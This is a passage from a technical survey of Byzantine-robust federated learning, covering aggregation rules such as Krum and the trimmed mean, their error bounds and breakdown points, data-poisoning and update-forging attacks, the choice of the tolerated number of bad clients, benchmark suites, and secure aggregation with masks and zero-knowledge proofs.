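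Krum's lower bound comes from a list of ten updates, six 0s and four 1s. Krum returns 0, because each 0 has more identical neighbours than each 1. If two of the 0s are false, the honest updates are four 0s and four 1s, with a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25. Krum's squared error is also 0.25, so κ* is at least 1. Both medians also return 0 on this list, so the same lower bound applies to them.

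Multi-Krum does badly on a different list. Two honest hospitals send −1, six send 0, and two attackers send a value just under 1. With m = 8, the rule drops the two updates with the worst scores, which are the −1s because they are slightly farther from the zeros than the attackers' updates. The rule returns about 0.25, while the honest mean is −0.25. The squared error of 0.25 is 1.33 times the honest variance of 0.1875.

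For the upper bound, Bareilles and colleagues take Krum's limit or the following expression, whichever is smaller:

κ* ≤ (n − f)/(n − 2f) · (√((n − 2f)/m) + √(2f/m) + f/m)²

With n = 10, f = 2 and m = 8, this is 1.33 × (0.87 + 0.71 + 0.25)² = 4.43. The formula gives a better value than Krum's 7.77 only if the server averages at least five updates.

These figures do not prove that Multi-Krum is safer than Krum, since the true value could be 1 for Krum and 4 for Multi-Krum. The ranges still overlap with 100 clients and f = 10, where Krum lies between 1.2 and 6.6 and Multi-Krum with m = 90 lies between 0.5 and 2.6. The worst-case bound is smaller for Multi-Krum than for Krum, and smaller still for the trimmed mean. Even the trimmed mean's guarantee is weak, because its convergence bound allows a final squared gradient of 4 × 2.67·G², or 10.7G², which means a gradient about 3.3 times as long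 as the typical difference between one hospital's gradient and the average.

A smaller upper bound on κ does not reliably mean better results either. In the tests of mixing with 17 clients, the geometric median on its own withstood the worst attack much better than the trimmed mean did, even though its bound is higher, 8.3 against 3.9. The coefficient describes the worst possible list of updates, including the worst possible honest updates, which attackers do not choose.

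Mixing lowers the proven bound on κ only when a small share of clients is Byzantine. With ten clients and f = 2, the bound after mixing is 2(κ + 1), which is higher than κ for every rule. For a small federation, the large gains in the 17-client tests are a better reason to use mixing than the theorem.

### Why differences between clients lower the breakdown point

The convergence bound assumes that the honest gradients' variance stays below some G² for all weights. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, showed that this fails even for simple regression. In their example, two honest clients share a model with one weight w, and each holds a single data point. The first client's gradient is w and the second's is always 0. The variance is w²/4, which has no upper limit. They replaced the assumption with (G, B)-gradient dissimilarity, which lets the variance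 grow with the gradient:

variance of the honest gradients ≤ G² + B²·‖mean honest gradient‖²

In the example, the mean gradient is w/2, so G = 0 and B = 1 fit exactly. Roughly, G measures how much the clients' gradients still differ at the best shared model, where the mean gradient is zero, and B measures how unequal the gradients are in size.

Under this condition, no algorithm can give any guarantee unless

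f/n < 1/(2 + B²)

Below that share, some error always remains. If the average loss is strongly convex with curvature at least μ, there are cases in which the final loss exceeds the best possible loss by at least

(1/(8μ)) · f/(n − (2 + B²)f) · G²

and the squared gradient is at least ¼·f/(n − (2 + B²)f)·G². The table applies these formulas to ten hospitals.

| B² | Breakdown point | Most Byzantine hospitals out of ten | Squared gradient that can remain when f = 2 |
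|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 4 | 0.08G² |
| 1 | 1/3 | 3 | 0.13G² |
| 2 | 1/4 | 2 | 0.25G² |
| 3 | 1/5 | 1 | No limit |

The proof constructs two situations that the server cannot tell apart. Suppose the data of two hospitals strongly favours setting a weight to some value z, and the data of two others favours 0 just as strongly. The data of the remaining six favours 0 only slightly, because their patients have little bearing on this weight. If the two hospitals that strongly favour 0 are lying, the best value for the honest eight is close to z, because the other six have little effect on it. If the two that favour z are lying, the best value is 0. The server receives the same updates either way, so whatever value it chooses is wrong by at least about half of z in one of the two cases.

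This explains how eight honest hospitals out of ten can fail to outvote two attackers. Only four hospitals have informative data on this weight, and two of them are the attackers. The weaker the other six gradients are, the larger z can be. Once f/n reaches 1/(2 + B²), the assumption places no limit on z.

The attackers in this construction follow the protocol, as if they were honest hospitals with different patients. A better test would not help, because their updates contain nothing to detect. More data would not help either. Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026) note in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* that with one shared model, the error stays above zero even if every client has unlimited data.

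Robust gradient descent comes close to the limit in theory. If κB² < 1, the squared gradient, averaged over the rounds, settles at or below

κG²/(1 − κB²)

A rule with the smallest possible κ, f/(n − 2f), would bring this to within a factor of four of the lower bound. No known rule has exactly that κ, and the difference is large for small federations. With ten clients and f = 2, a rule with the smallest possible κ would satisfy the condition for B² up to 3. The trimmed mean, with a proven κ of 2.67, satisfies it only if B² is below 0.375, and Krum, with a proven κ of 7.77, only if B² is below 0.13.

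In experiments, robust aggregation failed well before half the clients were Byzantine. Allouah and colleagues trained a simple classifier on handwritten digits with ten honest clients, each holding images of a single digit, and one to nine Byzantine clients that reversed their gradients. They applied mixing, then Krum, the trimmed mean or one of two medians. All four combinations failed once more than a quarter of the clients were Byzantine, which is the theoretical breakdown point for B² = 2. On a regression task where they could compute the constants in their upper bound, the bound followed the shape of the measured error, but above a quarter it exceeded the loss before training and was therefore uninformative.

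It is hard for an operator to determine G and B for its own federation. For strongly convex problems, *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) gives a worst-case upper bound on B² of 2(L/μ − 1), where L/μ is the ratio of the loss's largest curvature to its smallest. A ratio of 2 already allows B² = 2. The formula does not apply to neural networks, which are not strongly convex, and Allouah and colleagues had to estimate G and B with a heuristic even for their simple classifier.

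### What momentum and personal models can change

These results assume that clients compute exact gradients. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, extended them to random batches with noise of variance σ². Without momentum, the error that remains is of order

κ(σ² + G²)/(1 − κB²)

Momentum removes σ² from this expression but not G². They also proved lower bounds of the same order, so a better analysis of the same methods cannot remove the G² term. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) proves that adding noise for privacy increases the minimum error further.

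This theory does not cover a server that has trustworthy data of its own, since such a server can judge updates by something other than their distance from one another. Another way to avoid the theory's limits is to give each client a partly different model. Toso and colleagues let clients share the layers that turn an input into features, while each client fits its own final layer. The server aggregates only the updates to the shared layers, using momentum and a robust rule. Under their assumptions, the permanent error from differences between clients disappears, and the remaining error shrinks with more rounds and more data per client.

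The main assumption is that one set of features, combined with a suitable final layer, fits every honest client's data. This is plausible for hospitals whose scanners and patient mixes differ but whose images show the same anatomy, and less plausible if a children's hospital needs features that the others never use. Ten hospitals would also end up with ten different models, each needing its own testing.

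### The cost of many weights

The errors of the median and trimmed mean grow with the number of weights, d, even though d does not appear in the coefficient κ. The growth comes from V, which adds up the variation in every weight. If each weight has variance σ², V is about dσ², so a squared error of κV means an error of about σ√(κd).

Statisticians have developed stronger rules whose error does not depend on d, provided the honest updates have a variance of at most σ² in every direction. Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena (2023), in *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions*, describe the procedure that the practical ones share. The server

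1. finds the direction in which the updates vary most,
2. returns their average if the variance in that direction is below a threshold, such as 9σ², and
3. otherwise removes or down-weights the updates that lie far out in that direction, then repeats.

This works because attackers cannot move the average far without creating variance. If a share ε of the clients sits at distance D from the honest mean, the average moves by εD, and the variance in that direction rises by about εD². A threshold of kσ² therefore limits D to about σ√(k/ε) and the shift to about σ√(kε), regardless of the number of weights. Shifting one weight in a million by 10 may get past Krum, but the variance it creates is easy to detect.

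Finding the direction is difficult because exact methods take time proportional to d³, where d is the number of weights. Choudhary and colleagues estimate 150 seconds on one processor core for 10,000 weights. A small image network has about 300,000, which would take 27,000 times as long, or 47 days for each round of training. Implementations therefore split the weights into chunks of, say, 1,000 and filter each chunk separately.

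The HIDRA attack exploits the filter's division of updates into chunks. All malicious clients send the same update, which points against the honest average and keeps the variance in every chunk just under the threshold, so the filter removes nothing. The error in each chunk is of order σ√ε, and the errors in c chunks combine to order σ√(εc). For a million weights in chunks of 1,000, the total error is about 32 times that of a single chunk. With 20% of the updates corrupted, accuracy fell in several tests from over 80% to below 10%, while earlier attacks had reduced it by less than five percentage points.

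Choudhary and colleagues also proved that, for some inputs, a fast strong filter could be used to quickly find the direction of greatest variance, and they expected this bottleneck to be hard to avoid. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) introduced RandEigen, a randomised filter that processes all the weights together. Its running time is nearly proportional to nd, its error is of the best possible order, and it does not require the honest variance to be known in advance.

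With only ten hospitals, strong filters need little computation but also bring little benefit. Ten updates vary in at most nine directions, so the server can find the largest variance from a ten-by-ten table of inner products, using about as much computation as Krum. Eight honest updates vary in at most seven directions, however many weights they contain, so at least one direction has at least a seventh of the total variance V. Replacing √V in an error bound with the square root of the largest variance in one direction can therefore reduce the bound by a factor of at most √7, or about 2.6. Strong filters are more useful in federations with many clients.

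### Where the result is allowed to lie

A rule's output can be close to the honest mean and still be something that no combination of honest updates would produce. Research on distributed computing uses stricter requirements, called validity conditions, to specify where the output may lie. Convex validity requires it to be a weighted average of the honest updates, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. Cambus, Milentijević and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Validity Conditions for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning*, consider this too strict for large models, because it is possible only if n > (d + 1)f. A model with a million weights would need more than a million clients to tolerate one Byzantine client.

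A proposed alternative to convex validity requires the output to lie in the smallest ball that contains all honest updates. For example, the honest updates (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) have a coordinate-wise median of (0, 0, 0). The coordinates of any weighted average of these updates add up to 1, so the median violates convex validity. The smallest ball containing the updates has its centre at (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) and a radius of 0.82. The median is 0.58 from the centre, so it satisfies the new condition, even though it leaves the model unchanged.

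Meeting the exact ball condition can also require more clients as the number of weights grows. Cambus and colleagues therefore allow the output to lie up to c times the radius from the centre. When most clients are honest, their own rule achieves this with c below √2, and the geometric median does so with a larger c. The honest mean lies inside the ball, so their rule's output is less than 2.42 radii from it.

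This guarantee holds for any distribution of data, but the ball must be large enough to include the most unusual honest client. If seven hospitals send 0 and one sends 10, the radius is 5, whereas the standard deviation is 3.3. A single unusual client, such as a children's hospital, can therefore leave attackers more room to distort the result under the ball condition than under a condition based on variance. Neither condition ensures that the children's hospital's patients influence the model.

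### Training without a server

Decentralised federated learning has no server, and each client exchanges models with its neighbours in a network. Researchers have proposed it for healthcare and autonomous driving. It removes the need to trust a server, but a Byzantine client can send different models to different neighbours, and the one-third limit on faulty participants from the Byzantine generals problem applies again. *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2024) extended this limit from fully connected networks to sparse ones.

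Their condition compares two quantities. The first, b, is the largest number of Byzantine neighbours that any honest client has, if all links count equally. The second is the algebraic connectivity of the honest clients' network, which is high when many links join each part of the network to the rest and low when few do. Guarantees are possible only if 2b is below the connectivity. When all n clients are linked to each other and f of them are Byzantine, the connectivity equals the number of honest clients, n − f, so the condition is 2f < n − f, or f < n/3. If ten hospitals form a ring and one is Byzantine, b is 1 and the other nine form a chain with a connectivity of only 0.12. The ring fails the condition by a wide margin because two of the honest hospitals receive half of their incoming information from the attacker.

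Each exchange brings the honest clients closer to agreement but also lets attackers shift the value they agree on. These shifts accumulate, so the total error may be larger after several exchanges than after one.

Aggregation rules designed for a server do not transfer easily to systems without one. *Byzantine Accountability Without Consensus* (2026) identifies three obstacles for rules such as Krum. First, each score depends on all the updates, so clients cannot combine partial results. Second, a tiny difference between two clients' lists of updates can change which update the rule selects. Third, attackers can send conflicting updates to different clients, so honest clients have to agree on whom to exclude.

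*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced BALANCE, in which each client ignores any model that is too far from its own. Unlike some earlier methods, BALANCE does not assume that every client is linked to every other, or that each client knows what share of its neighbours is malicious. Honest clients provably end up near a good model in the strongly convex case. However, a client may also reject honest neighbours whose data is very different from its own, even though it could learn most from them.

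### What a convergence theorem does not promise

A convergence theorem of this kind bounds the gradient of the honest clients' average training loss. It does not guarantee that the finished model is accurate, since a poor neural network can also have a small gradient. The theorem also applies only to the training data, not to new data such as next year's patients or a road in another country.

It also does not guarantee a good model for every participant. If the best weight is 0 for seven hospitals and 1 for three others, the average gradient is zero at 0.3, which suits none of them.

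A model can satisfy the theorem and still miss every case of a rare condition. Suppose the condition appears in one scan in 10,000. Even if the average gradient on those scans were 100G long, they would add only 0.01G to the overall gradient, or 0.0001G² after squaring. For ten hospitals with f = 2, the lower bound on the squared gradient is about 0.08G² in the worst case, some 800 times as much.

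All of these guarantees also depend on f. If the server sets f = 2 and three clients are Byzantine, none of the guarantees applies, and the server may not be able to detect this from the updates.

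## 2021 to 2026: how strong real faults and attackers are

The convergence theorems hold only while no more than f clients are Byzantine, and they provide no way to estimate how many to expect. Most experiments have assumed that a large share are Byzantine, often a fifth to a half of all clients, and that each can send any list of numbers. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) argued that large production systems do not face such attackers. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Google, which trains its phone keyboard by federated learning, and the other two had designed some of the strongest attacks then known.

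### What it costs to control a client

Google's keyboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of its clients would control 250 million phones. To forge updates, the attacker has to break into each phone's operating system. They would need to buy phones at about $25 each, or rent a network of hacked ones that security software has missed, and then pay engineers to keep the malicious code compatible with an app that changes often. Anyone with that much access could earn more by stealing passwords. An insider at the company might reach a large share of clients, but would probably control the server too, in which case the aggregation rule would offer no protection.

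Poisoning a phone's data is easier than forging its updates because the phone's own software computes the update from the poisoned data. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimated that an attacker could realistically poison the data of at most about 0.1% of clients and forge updates from at most about 0.01%. They based these limits on surveys and discussions among practitioners, not on records of attacks. They considered only attacks that lower overall accuracy, and so excluded backdoors.

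They tested the plain average on handwritten characters, on CIFAR-10 and on shopping records. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Data | Clients (chosen per round) | No attack | 0.1% with poisoned data | 0.01% forging updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters | 34,000 (50) | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 (25) | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Shopping records | 5,000 (25) | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

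The exact losses are uncertain. Elsewhere, the same paper reports losses on handwritten characters of about 5 points for poisoned data and 2 for forged updates, which reverses the order of the two attacks. The last CIFAR-10 figure also cannot describe a fixed set of hacked devices, because 0.01% of 1,000 clients is a tenth of a client.

With norm clipping, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, the loss was at most one point at these attack rates, and in most tests it stayed below one point even with 1% of clients compromised. Clipping takes about as much server computation as plain averaging, so Shejwalkar and colleagues questioned whether production systems need anything more elaborate. They also recommend capping how many examples each client may train on. The cap prevents a client from adding mislabelled examples until its update grows large, which is how their data poisoning worked against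 plain averaging.

### Why the plain average survived

Random sampling provides much of this protection for phones. If 0.01% of clients are compromised and the server picks 50 per round, only about one round in 200 includes an attacker.

But one round can be enough to destroy a model trained with a plain average. The attacker multiplies its update by a huge constant, such as 10²⁰, and the model stops learning. Over 500 rounds of 50 clients, the chance of picking at least one attacker is about 92%. The reported accuracy does not show this damage because Shejwalkar and colleagues recorded the highest accuracy in any round, which can be the round just before the attack. An operator who saves and tests old versions of the model could restore the version from that round, but would then need a way to resume training. The results for clipping are more convincing because a clipped attacker cannot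 destroy the model in one round. In a run of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients forging updates, accuracy fell by less than 5 points with clipping and did not fall with Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean.

Sampling from a large fleet of cars would dilute attackers in much the same way, but a federation of ten hospitals lacks this protection. One hospital is 10% of the clients, a hundred times the 0.1% limit, and it takes part in every round.

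Shejwalkar and colleagues dismissed forged updates from institutions as impractical. They argued that a bank or hospital is bound by contract and has professionals to maintain its software, and that an attacker would need access to its systems throughout training, whereas stealing data requires only brief access. They instead simulated 50 institutions, each with data from many users, a few of whom supplied poisoned data. Plain averaging lost almost no accuracy, even when all the bad users belonged to a few institutions.

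This is a reasonable case against worrying much about sabotage by a partner hospital, though it depends on how well hospitals protect their systems. It is a weaker case against robust aggregation, because contracts do not prevent accidents. An export script that swaps two labels corrupts a hospital's whole dataset rather than a few patients' records. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that a server cannot tell such a fault from an attack on accuracy, but they do not estimate how often faults occur.

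### When the plain mean beats robust rules

If the realistic danger is wrong labels, a robust aggregation rule can do more harm than the labels do. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* for clients that follow the protocol but may have wrong labels.

Suppose nine honest hospitals and one with bad labels train a weight that matters for only one disease, which only one of the honest hospitals treats. That hospital sends 1, the other eight honest hospitals send 0, and the faulty one sends −0.5. The honest mean is 0.11. The plain mean of all ten is 0.05, which is too low but has the right sign. A trimmed mean with f = 1 drops the −0.5 and the 1 and returns 0, so the model never learns about the disease. If the faulty hospital had sent −100, the plain mean would have been −9.9 and the trimmed mean still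 0. Which mean is closer to the honest one therefore depends on how far bad labels can move an update.

Changing an example's label does not move the gradient very far in a simple classifier. The model has one block of weights per class, and in each block the gradient on an example with features x is x multiplied by a number between −1 and 1. Changing the label adds x to one block and subtracts it from another, so the shift has length √2·‖x‖, whatever the wrong label is.

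Let δ be the share of clients with poisoned labels. Let ξ be the largest distance between an honest client's gradient and the honest mean, and A the largest distance between a poisoned client's gradient and that mean. Leaving out constants, the squared gradient that remains after long training is at most of order

- δ²A² for the plain mean,
- δ²ξ²/(1 − 2δ)² for the trimmed mean,
- δξ² for centred clipping.

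No method that treats all clients alike can guarantee an error below order δ²·min(A², ξ²), where δ is the fraction of clients that are poisoned. The plain mean therefore has the best possible order when A is no larger than ξ, which means that poisoned clients are no more unusual than the most unusual honest one. The plain mean also has no breakdown point in this setting, whereas the trimmed mean's bound includes the factor 1/(1 − 2δ)², which rises steeply as δ approaches one half. This factor is 1.6 when one client in ten is poisoned and 25 when four in ten are.

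Peng and colleagues tested this with ten clients, one of which replaced each label y with 9 − y or with the class the model gave the lowest probability. When every client held a single class, the plain mean did best on both handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, although it fell short of training without an attack. Part of that shortfall was unavoidable because only the poisoned client had examples of its class. When all clients had the same mix of classes, the plain mean had no advantage, and with a simple classifier on the digits it was clearly worse than the robust rules. Yin and colleagues had found the same in 2018 using the 9 − y label swap and evenly divided data.

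The condition is demanding. Researchers often divide a dataset by drawing each client's mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter controls how uneven the mixes are. At 10 the mixes are nearly equal, and at 0.1 most clients have only a few classes. In Peng and colleagues' tests on digits, the plain mean won at every rate of label swapping only when the parameter was 0.01, which gives almost every client a single class. Few general hospitals differ that much in the diseases they see, though specialist clinics might.

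### What poisoned data can imitate

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) proved in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* that poisoned data is not much weaker than a forged update in one broad class of systems. Both arguments for simple defences therefore rest on an assumption that is false for those systems.

Linear regression shows how an attacker can choose a gradient by choosing data. For a model with weights w, an input x and a target y, the squared error ½(w·x − y)² has the gradient (w·x − y)·x. To produce any desired gradient v, the attacker sets

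x = v/‖v‖ and y = w·x − ‖v‖

which gives exactly v. With a single weight of 2, an attacker who wants a gradient of 100 adds the example x = 1, y = −98. One invented record has the same effect as a forged update.

This trick requires the attacker to know the current weights and change the data every round. The general proof avoids both requirements, as *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) explains. The attacker picks the model it wants, generates random inputs and labels them as that model would. The theorem covers personalised federated learning, in which clients have their own models as well as a shared one, and it requires that a client with enough data be guaranteed an accurate model. That guarantee gives honest clients a reason to join, but the attacker can exploit it because a system that learns reliably from data will also learn from false data. Farhadkhani and colleagues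 showed that such attacks work in practice on regression and classification.

Bareilles and colleagues cite this result and a 2025 paper by Bouaziz and colleagues as evidence that the two kinds of attack are equivalent more generally, even when training happens on a single machine.

These results are consistent with those of Peng and colleagues, because Peng's attackers can change only labels, while Farhadkhani and colleagues' attackers can invent as many whole records as they need. An attacker who targets a hospital archive falls between the two in strength. Pixel values have a fixed range and a scan can have only a few possible labels, so one false scan has a limited effect, but an intruder who can write to the archive can add thousands. Capping the number of examples per client limits this, as does checking records before training, which a hospital can do but a phone company cannot.

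Because of the equivalence, the limits on robust aggregation also apply to data poisoning. When clients' data differs greatly, no aggregation rule can fully protect the model, even if nobody can forge an update.

### Setting f too low or too high

Krum, the trimmed mean and most other robust rules need a value of f before training starts. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, worked out the cost of a wrong choice. Let q be the number of clients that really are Byzantine. If q is larger than f, the error can grow without limit. A trimmed mean that drops two values at each end, for example, keeps one of three enormous ones. If q is at most f, the robustness coefficient satisfies

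κ ≥ f/(n − q − f)

and some rule comes within a constant factor of this, although the proven factor is 84. With q = f the bound is the familiar f/(n − 2f). With q = 0 it is f/(n − f), so a rule that tolerates attackers has an error even when there are none. The error that remains after training, measured by the squared gradient, has a lower bound of the same form, multiplied by the variance G² of the honest gradients.

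Rules that don't require a value for f also have this drawback. Chen and colleagues list values of κ that Yang, Shi and Li derived in 2025 for federations without attackers. With ten clients, κ is 0.25 for the trimmed mean with f = 2, 0.67 for the coordinate-wise median and 1 for the geometric median.

Chen and colleagues then trained a network on CIFAR-10 with 16 clients and a trimmed mean. Byzantine clients sent random noise. The table gives accuracy in percent for very uneven mixes of classes (Dirichlet parameter 0.1) and nearly equal ones (10).

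| f | No attackers, uneven | No attackers, nearly equal | Four attackers, uneven | Four attackers, nearly equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6 | 80.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 62.3 | 79.5 | 12.9 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 51.9 | 78.3 | 11.5 | 25.7 |
| 4 | 48.5 | 77.9 | 54.6 | 75.8 |
| 7 | 43.4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 74.0 |

Setting f one too low was nearly as bad as having no defence. Setting it too high did little harm when clients had similar data but a lot when they did not. With uneven data and f = 4, the model did better with four attackers than with none, probably because the rule trimmed the attackers' extreme values instead of honest ones.

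If an operator expects either no attackers or four and cares only about average accuracy, the choice between f = 0 and f = 4 depends on how likely an attack is. With nearly equal data, f = 4 lowers accuracy by 2.3 points if nobody attacks and raises it by 65.8 if four clients do, so it is the better choice when the chance of an attack is above about 3%. With uneven data, it lowers accuracy by 17.1 points without an attack and raises it by 44.6 with one, so the chance has to be above 28%. This calculation overstates the benefit of robust rules in one respect, because any operator would notice an accuracy of 10% and stop training.

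### Estimating the number of bad clients

Some newer methods estimate the number from the updates. Karakulev, Zafar and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, assign each client a probability of being honest. The server

1. computes the average update, weighted by these probabilities, and the spread around it,
2. lowers the probability of clients that lie far from the average relative to the spread, and raises that of the others, and
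3. repeats until the numbers settle.

Each round, the server then adds up the probabilities to estimate how many clients are honest. In tests with 20 clients, eight of which sent enlarged updates with the sign reversed, the method reached 88% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Multi-Krum did equally well, but only because Karakulev and colleagues gave it the true number of attackers. The median and trimmed mean reached about 64%. Without attackers, the new method matched FedAvg.

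The proof of robustness applies to a slower procedure, which is given the number of attackers and searches for the tightest group of updates, but not to the faster approximation tested in the experiments.

Yang and Imam (2025), in *Secure and Private Federated Learning*, estimate f for Krum by sorting each client's distances to the others and looking for a jump. Their earlier version often set f too low because a few enormous updates created the largest jump, so moderately false updates were counted as honest. The new version removes extreme distances before looking for the jump.

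Both methods rely on bad updates looking clearly different from honest ones. The tests used reversed signs, random noise, wrong labels and a simple backdoor, but not the small-shift attacks of 2019, which leave no obvious gap between honest and false updates. Such estimates are probably more useful against faults than against careful attackers.

### When one fault affects every client

An operator can also choose f from the chance that a client goes wrong. Suppose each of ten hospitals is bad with probability 0.05 during a training run, independently of the others. The chance of exactly k bad hospitals is

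C(10, k) · 0.05ᵏ · 0.95¹⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k hospitals out of ten. Five or more are bad about 6 times in 100,000, so f = 4, the highest value any rule allows for ten clients, looks very safe.

Now add a fault in software that all ten hospitals use, with a probability of 0.01. It makes every hospital bad at once, and the chance of five or more becomes

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00006 ≈ 0.01

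or about 1 in 100, some 160 times as high. The table repeats the calculation for each f and adds the smallest κ that a rule can have when no client is bad.

| f | More than f bad, independent faults only | More than f bad, with the shared fault | Smallest κ with no bad clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 41% | 0 |
| 1 | 8.6% | 9.5% | 0.11 |
| 2 | 1.2% | 2.1% | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.10% | 1.1% | 0.43 |
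| 4 | 0.006% | 1.0% | 0.67 |

Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several components that were supposed to back each other up. Raising f from 3 to 4 makes independent faults 16 times less likely to defeat the rule, but it barely changes the total risk and raises the unavoidable error. Halving the chance of the shared fault would cut the total risk almost in half without reducing accuracy.

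Federated learning has several likely sources of shared faults. The server sends every client the same training program, and hospitals may use the same image-processing library or the same guidelines for labelling scans. A fault can be dangerous even if it doesn't reach every client. Suppose four of the ten hospitals have scanners from one manufacturer, and a faulty update hits all four with probability 0.01. With f = 4, one more bad hospital would exceed the limit, and the chance of at least one among the other six is 26%. The total risk is then about 27 in 10,000, more than 40 times the figure for independent faults.

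Robust aggregation cannot correct a fault that most clients share, and it may make the result worse. If a software fault inverts the images at seven of ten hospitals, the three correct hospitals are the outliers, and the aggregation rule discards their updates. Operators need other safeguards against such faults, such as testing new software at one hospital before the others install it, or checking the model on data processed by different software.

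### Comparing rules fairly

Published comparisons are a poor guide to which rule will work in a given federation. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, complain that researchers usually test a defence on its own, against few attacks and with settings that differ from paper to paper. Papers also describe the same setting differently. Karakulev and colleagues use a Dirichlet parameter of 1 to represent clients with the same data distribution, while Peng and colleagues use it to represent clients whose data differs mildly.

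Shared test suites remove some of these differences. Zhang and colleagues released FLPoison, which runs 15 attacks and 17 defences under three training algorithms. The choice of algorithm matters because the small-shift attack, for instance, was built for clients that send single gradients, while many backdoors were built for clients that train for longer before reporting. *ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025) presents a library in which one settings file defines a whole experiment. González and colleagues describe an earlier suite, Blades (2024), as good for repeating its own paper's experiments but hard to extend, though their library competes with it.

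ByzFL includes attacks that adapt to the defence. The small-shift attack and the reversed-gradient attack each have a strength setting, which most papers fix in advance. ByzFL tries a range of strengths and uses the one that moves the rule's output farthest from the honest mean. This is a stricter test than using a fixed strength, but not the strictest possible, because the largest error in one round is not always the most harmful over a whole run. *Fall of Empires* showed that a small error in the wrong direction can stop training.

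ByzFL then reports each rule's accuracy under the worst attack in the set. In González and colleagues' example, with ten honest and two Byzantine clients, the trimmed mean did well against the adaptive small-shift attack but badly against two others, so an average over attacks would have hidden the weakness. But like Shejwalkar and colleagues, ByzFL reports the highest accuracy reached at any point in training. Accuracy at the end, or at a point chosen with separate validation data, would be closer to what an operator gets.

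The way researchers divide the data among clients also affects the results. A Dirichlet split varies only how common each class is from client to client. Real hospitals also differ in their scanners, their patients and the way their doctors label images. A natural split, with one client per hospital or per writer, includes such differences, but it often has too few clients for the experiment. The handwritten characters came from 3,400 people, so Shejwalkar and colleagues divided each person's data into ten artificial parts to get 34,000 clients.

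A fair test also includes a run without attackers, since most federations will probably have none most of the time. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 clients, Shejwalkar and colleagues measured 86.6% accuracy for the plain average, the trimmed mean and norm clipping. Multi-Krum reached 86.2%, the geometric median 84.6%, the coordinate-wise median 84.2%, Bulyan 81.1% and Krum 46.9%. Overall accuracy can stay high even when accuracy drops for one group, so the results should be broken down by class and by client, especially for clients with unusual data.

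## 2017 to 2026: filtering updates the server may not see

The rules compared so far let the server read every client's update. Many federations do not want this, because an update can reveal the data used to compute it. In linear regression, the gradient on a single record is a multiple of that record, so the server learns a patient's measurements up to a common factor. Updates from neural networks trained on many records are harder to decode, but *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) cites several attacks that reconstructed clients' data from gradients. For hospitals, such a leak may also breach data-protection law.

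### Masks that cancel in a sum

In 2017, Bonawitz and colleagues introduced the usual remedy, secure aggregation, which lets the server see the sum of the updates but no individual update. Every pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One client adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it, so the mask cancels out in the sum. The example below has three clients and a model with one weight. All arithmetic is modulo 100, which keeps only the remainder after division by 100, so 138 becomes 38 and −1 becomes 99.

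| Client | Update | Masks | Message to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | + 47 + 82 | 38 |
| B | 11 | − 47 + 35 | 99 |
| C | 13 | − 82 − 35 | 96 |

The messages add up to 233, or 33 modulo 100, which is 9 + 11 + 13. Each message alone is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99, so it reveals nothing about the update. Real systems use a much larger modulus and a separate mask for every weight, and they must also handle clients that drop out. If C fails to report, the server gets 38 + 99, which is 37 modulo 100, instead of 9 + 11 = 20, and the other clients have to help it reconstruct C's masks.

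FedAvg needs only this sum, but the sum does not determine the median. Updates of 9, 11 and 13 add up to 33 and have a median of 11, while updates of 1, 2 and 30 also add up to 33 but have a median of 2. Krum needs the distances between updates, which the sum does not determine either. They are 2, 2 and 4 in the first case and 1, 28 and 29 in the second.

The masks also hide attackers. If C replaces 13 with 63, the total becomes 83, and the server cannot tell which client changed it, or whether any did. The server cannot enforce norm clipping either, because it can ask clients to shorten their updates but cannot check that they do. C can also spoil the total by subtracting the wrong mask. Bonawitz and colleagues guaranteed privacy but not a correct result, because they considered guaranteeing correctness "much harder to achieve".

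### Proving that an update is short

A client can prove that its update is short without showing it. In RoFL, each client

1. commits to every number in its masked update, which fixes the number without revealing it,
2. attaches a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the server that the update is within a length limit and reveals nothing else, and
3. sends both to the server, which checks the proofs, confirms that the masks cancel and recovers only the sum.

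Because the proof uses modular arithmetic, a large update can appear small. Modulo 100, for example, 10² is 0, so a client that sent 10 could give a valid proof that its squared length was 0. RoFL therefore also requires clients to prove that each number in the update is small.

The proofs take a lot of computing time. The table gives times for one round of training on CIFAR-10 with 48 clients and a network of 273,000 weights. Lycklama and colleagues extrapolated the two longest times.

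| What the client proves | Seconds per round | Data sent, relative to secure aggregation | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (secure aggregation only) | 21 | 1 | 86 |
| Total length | 2,250 | 36 | 85 |
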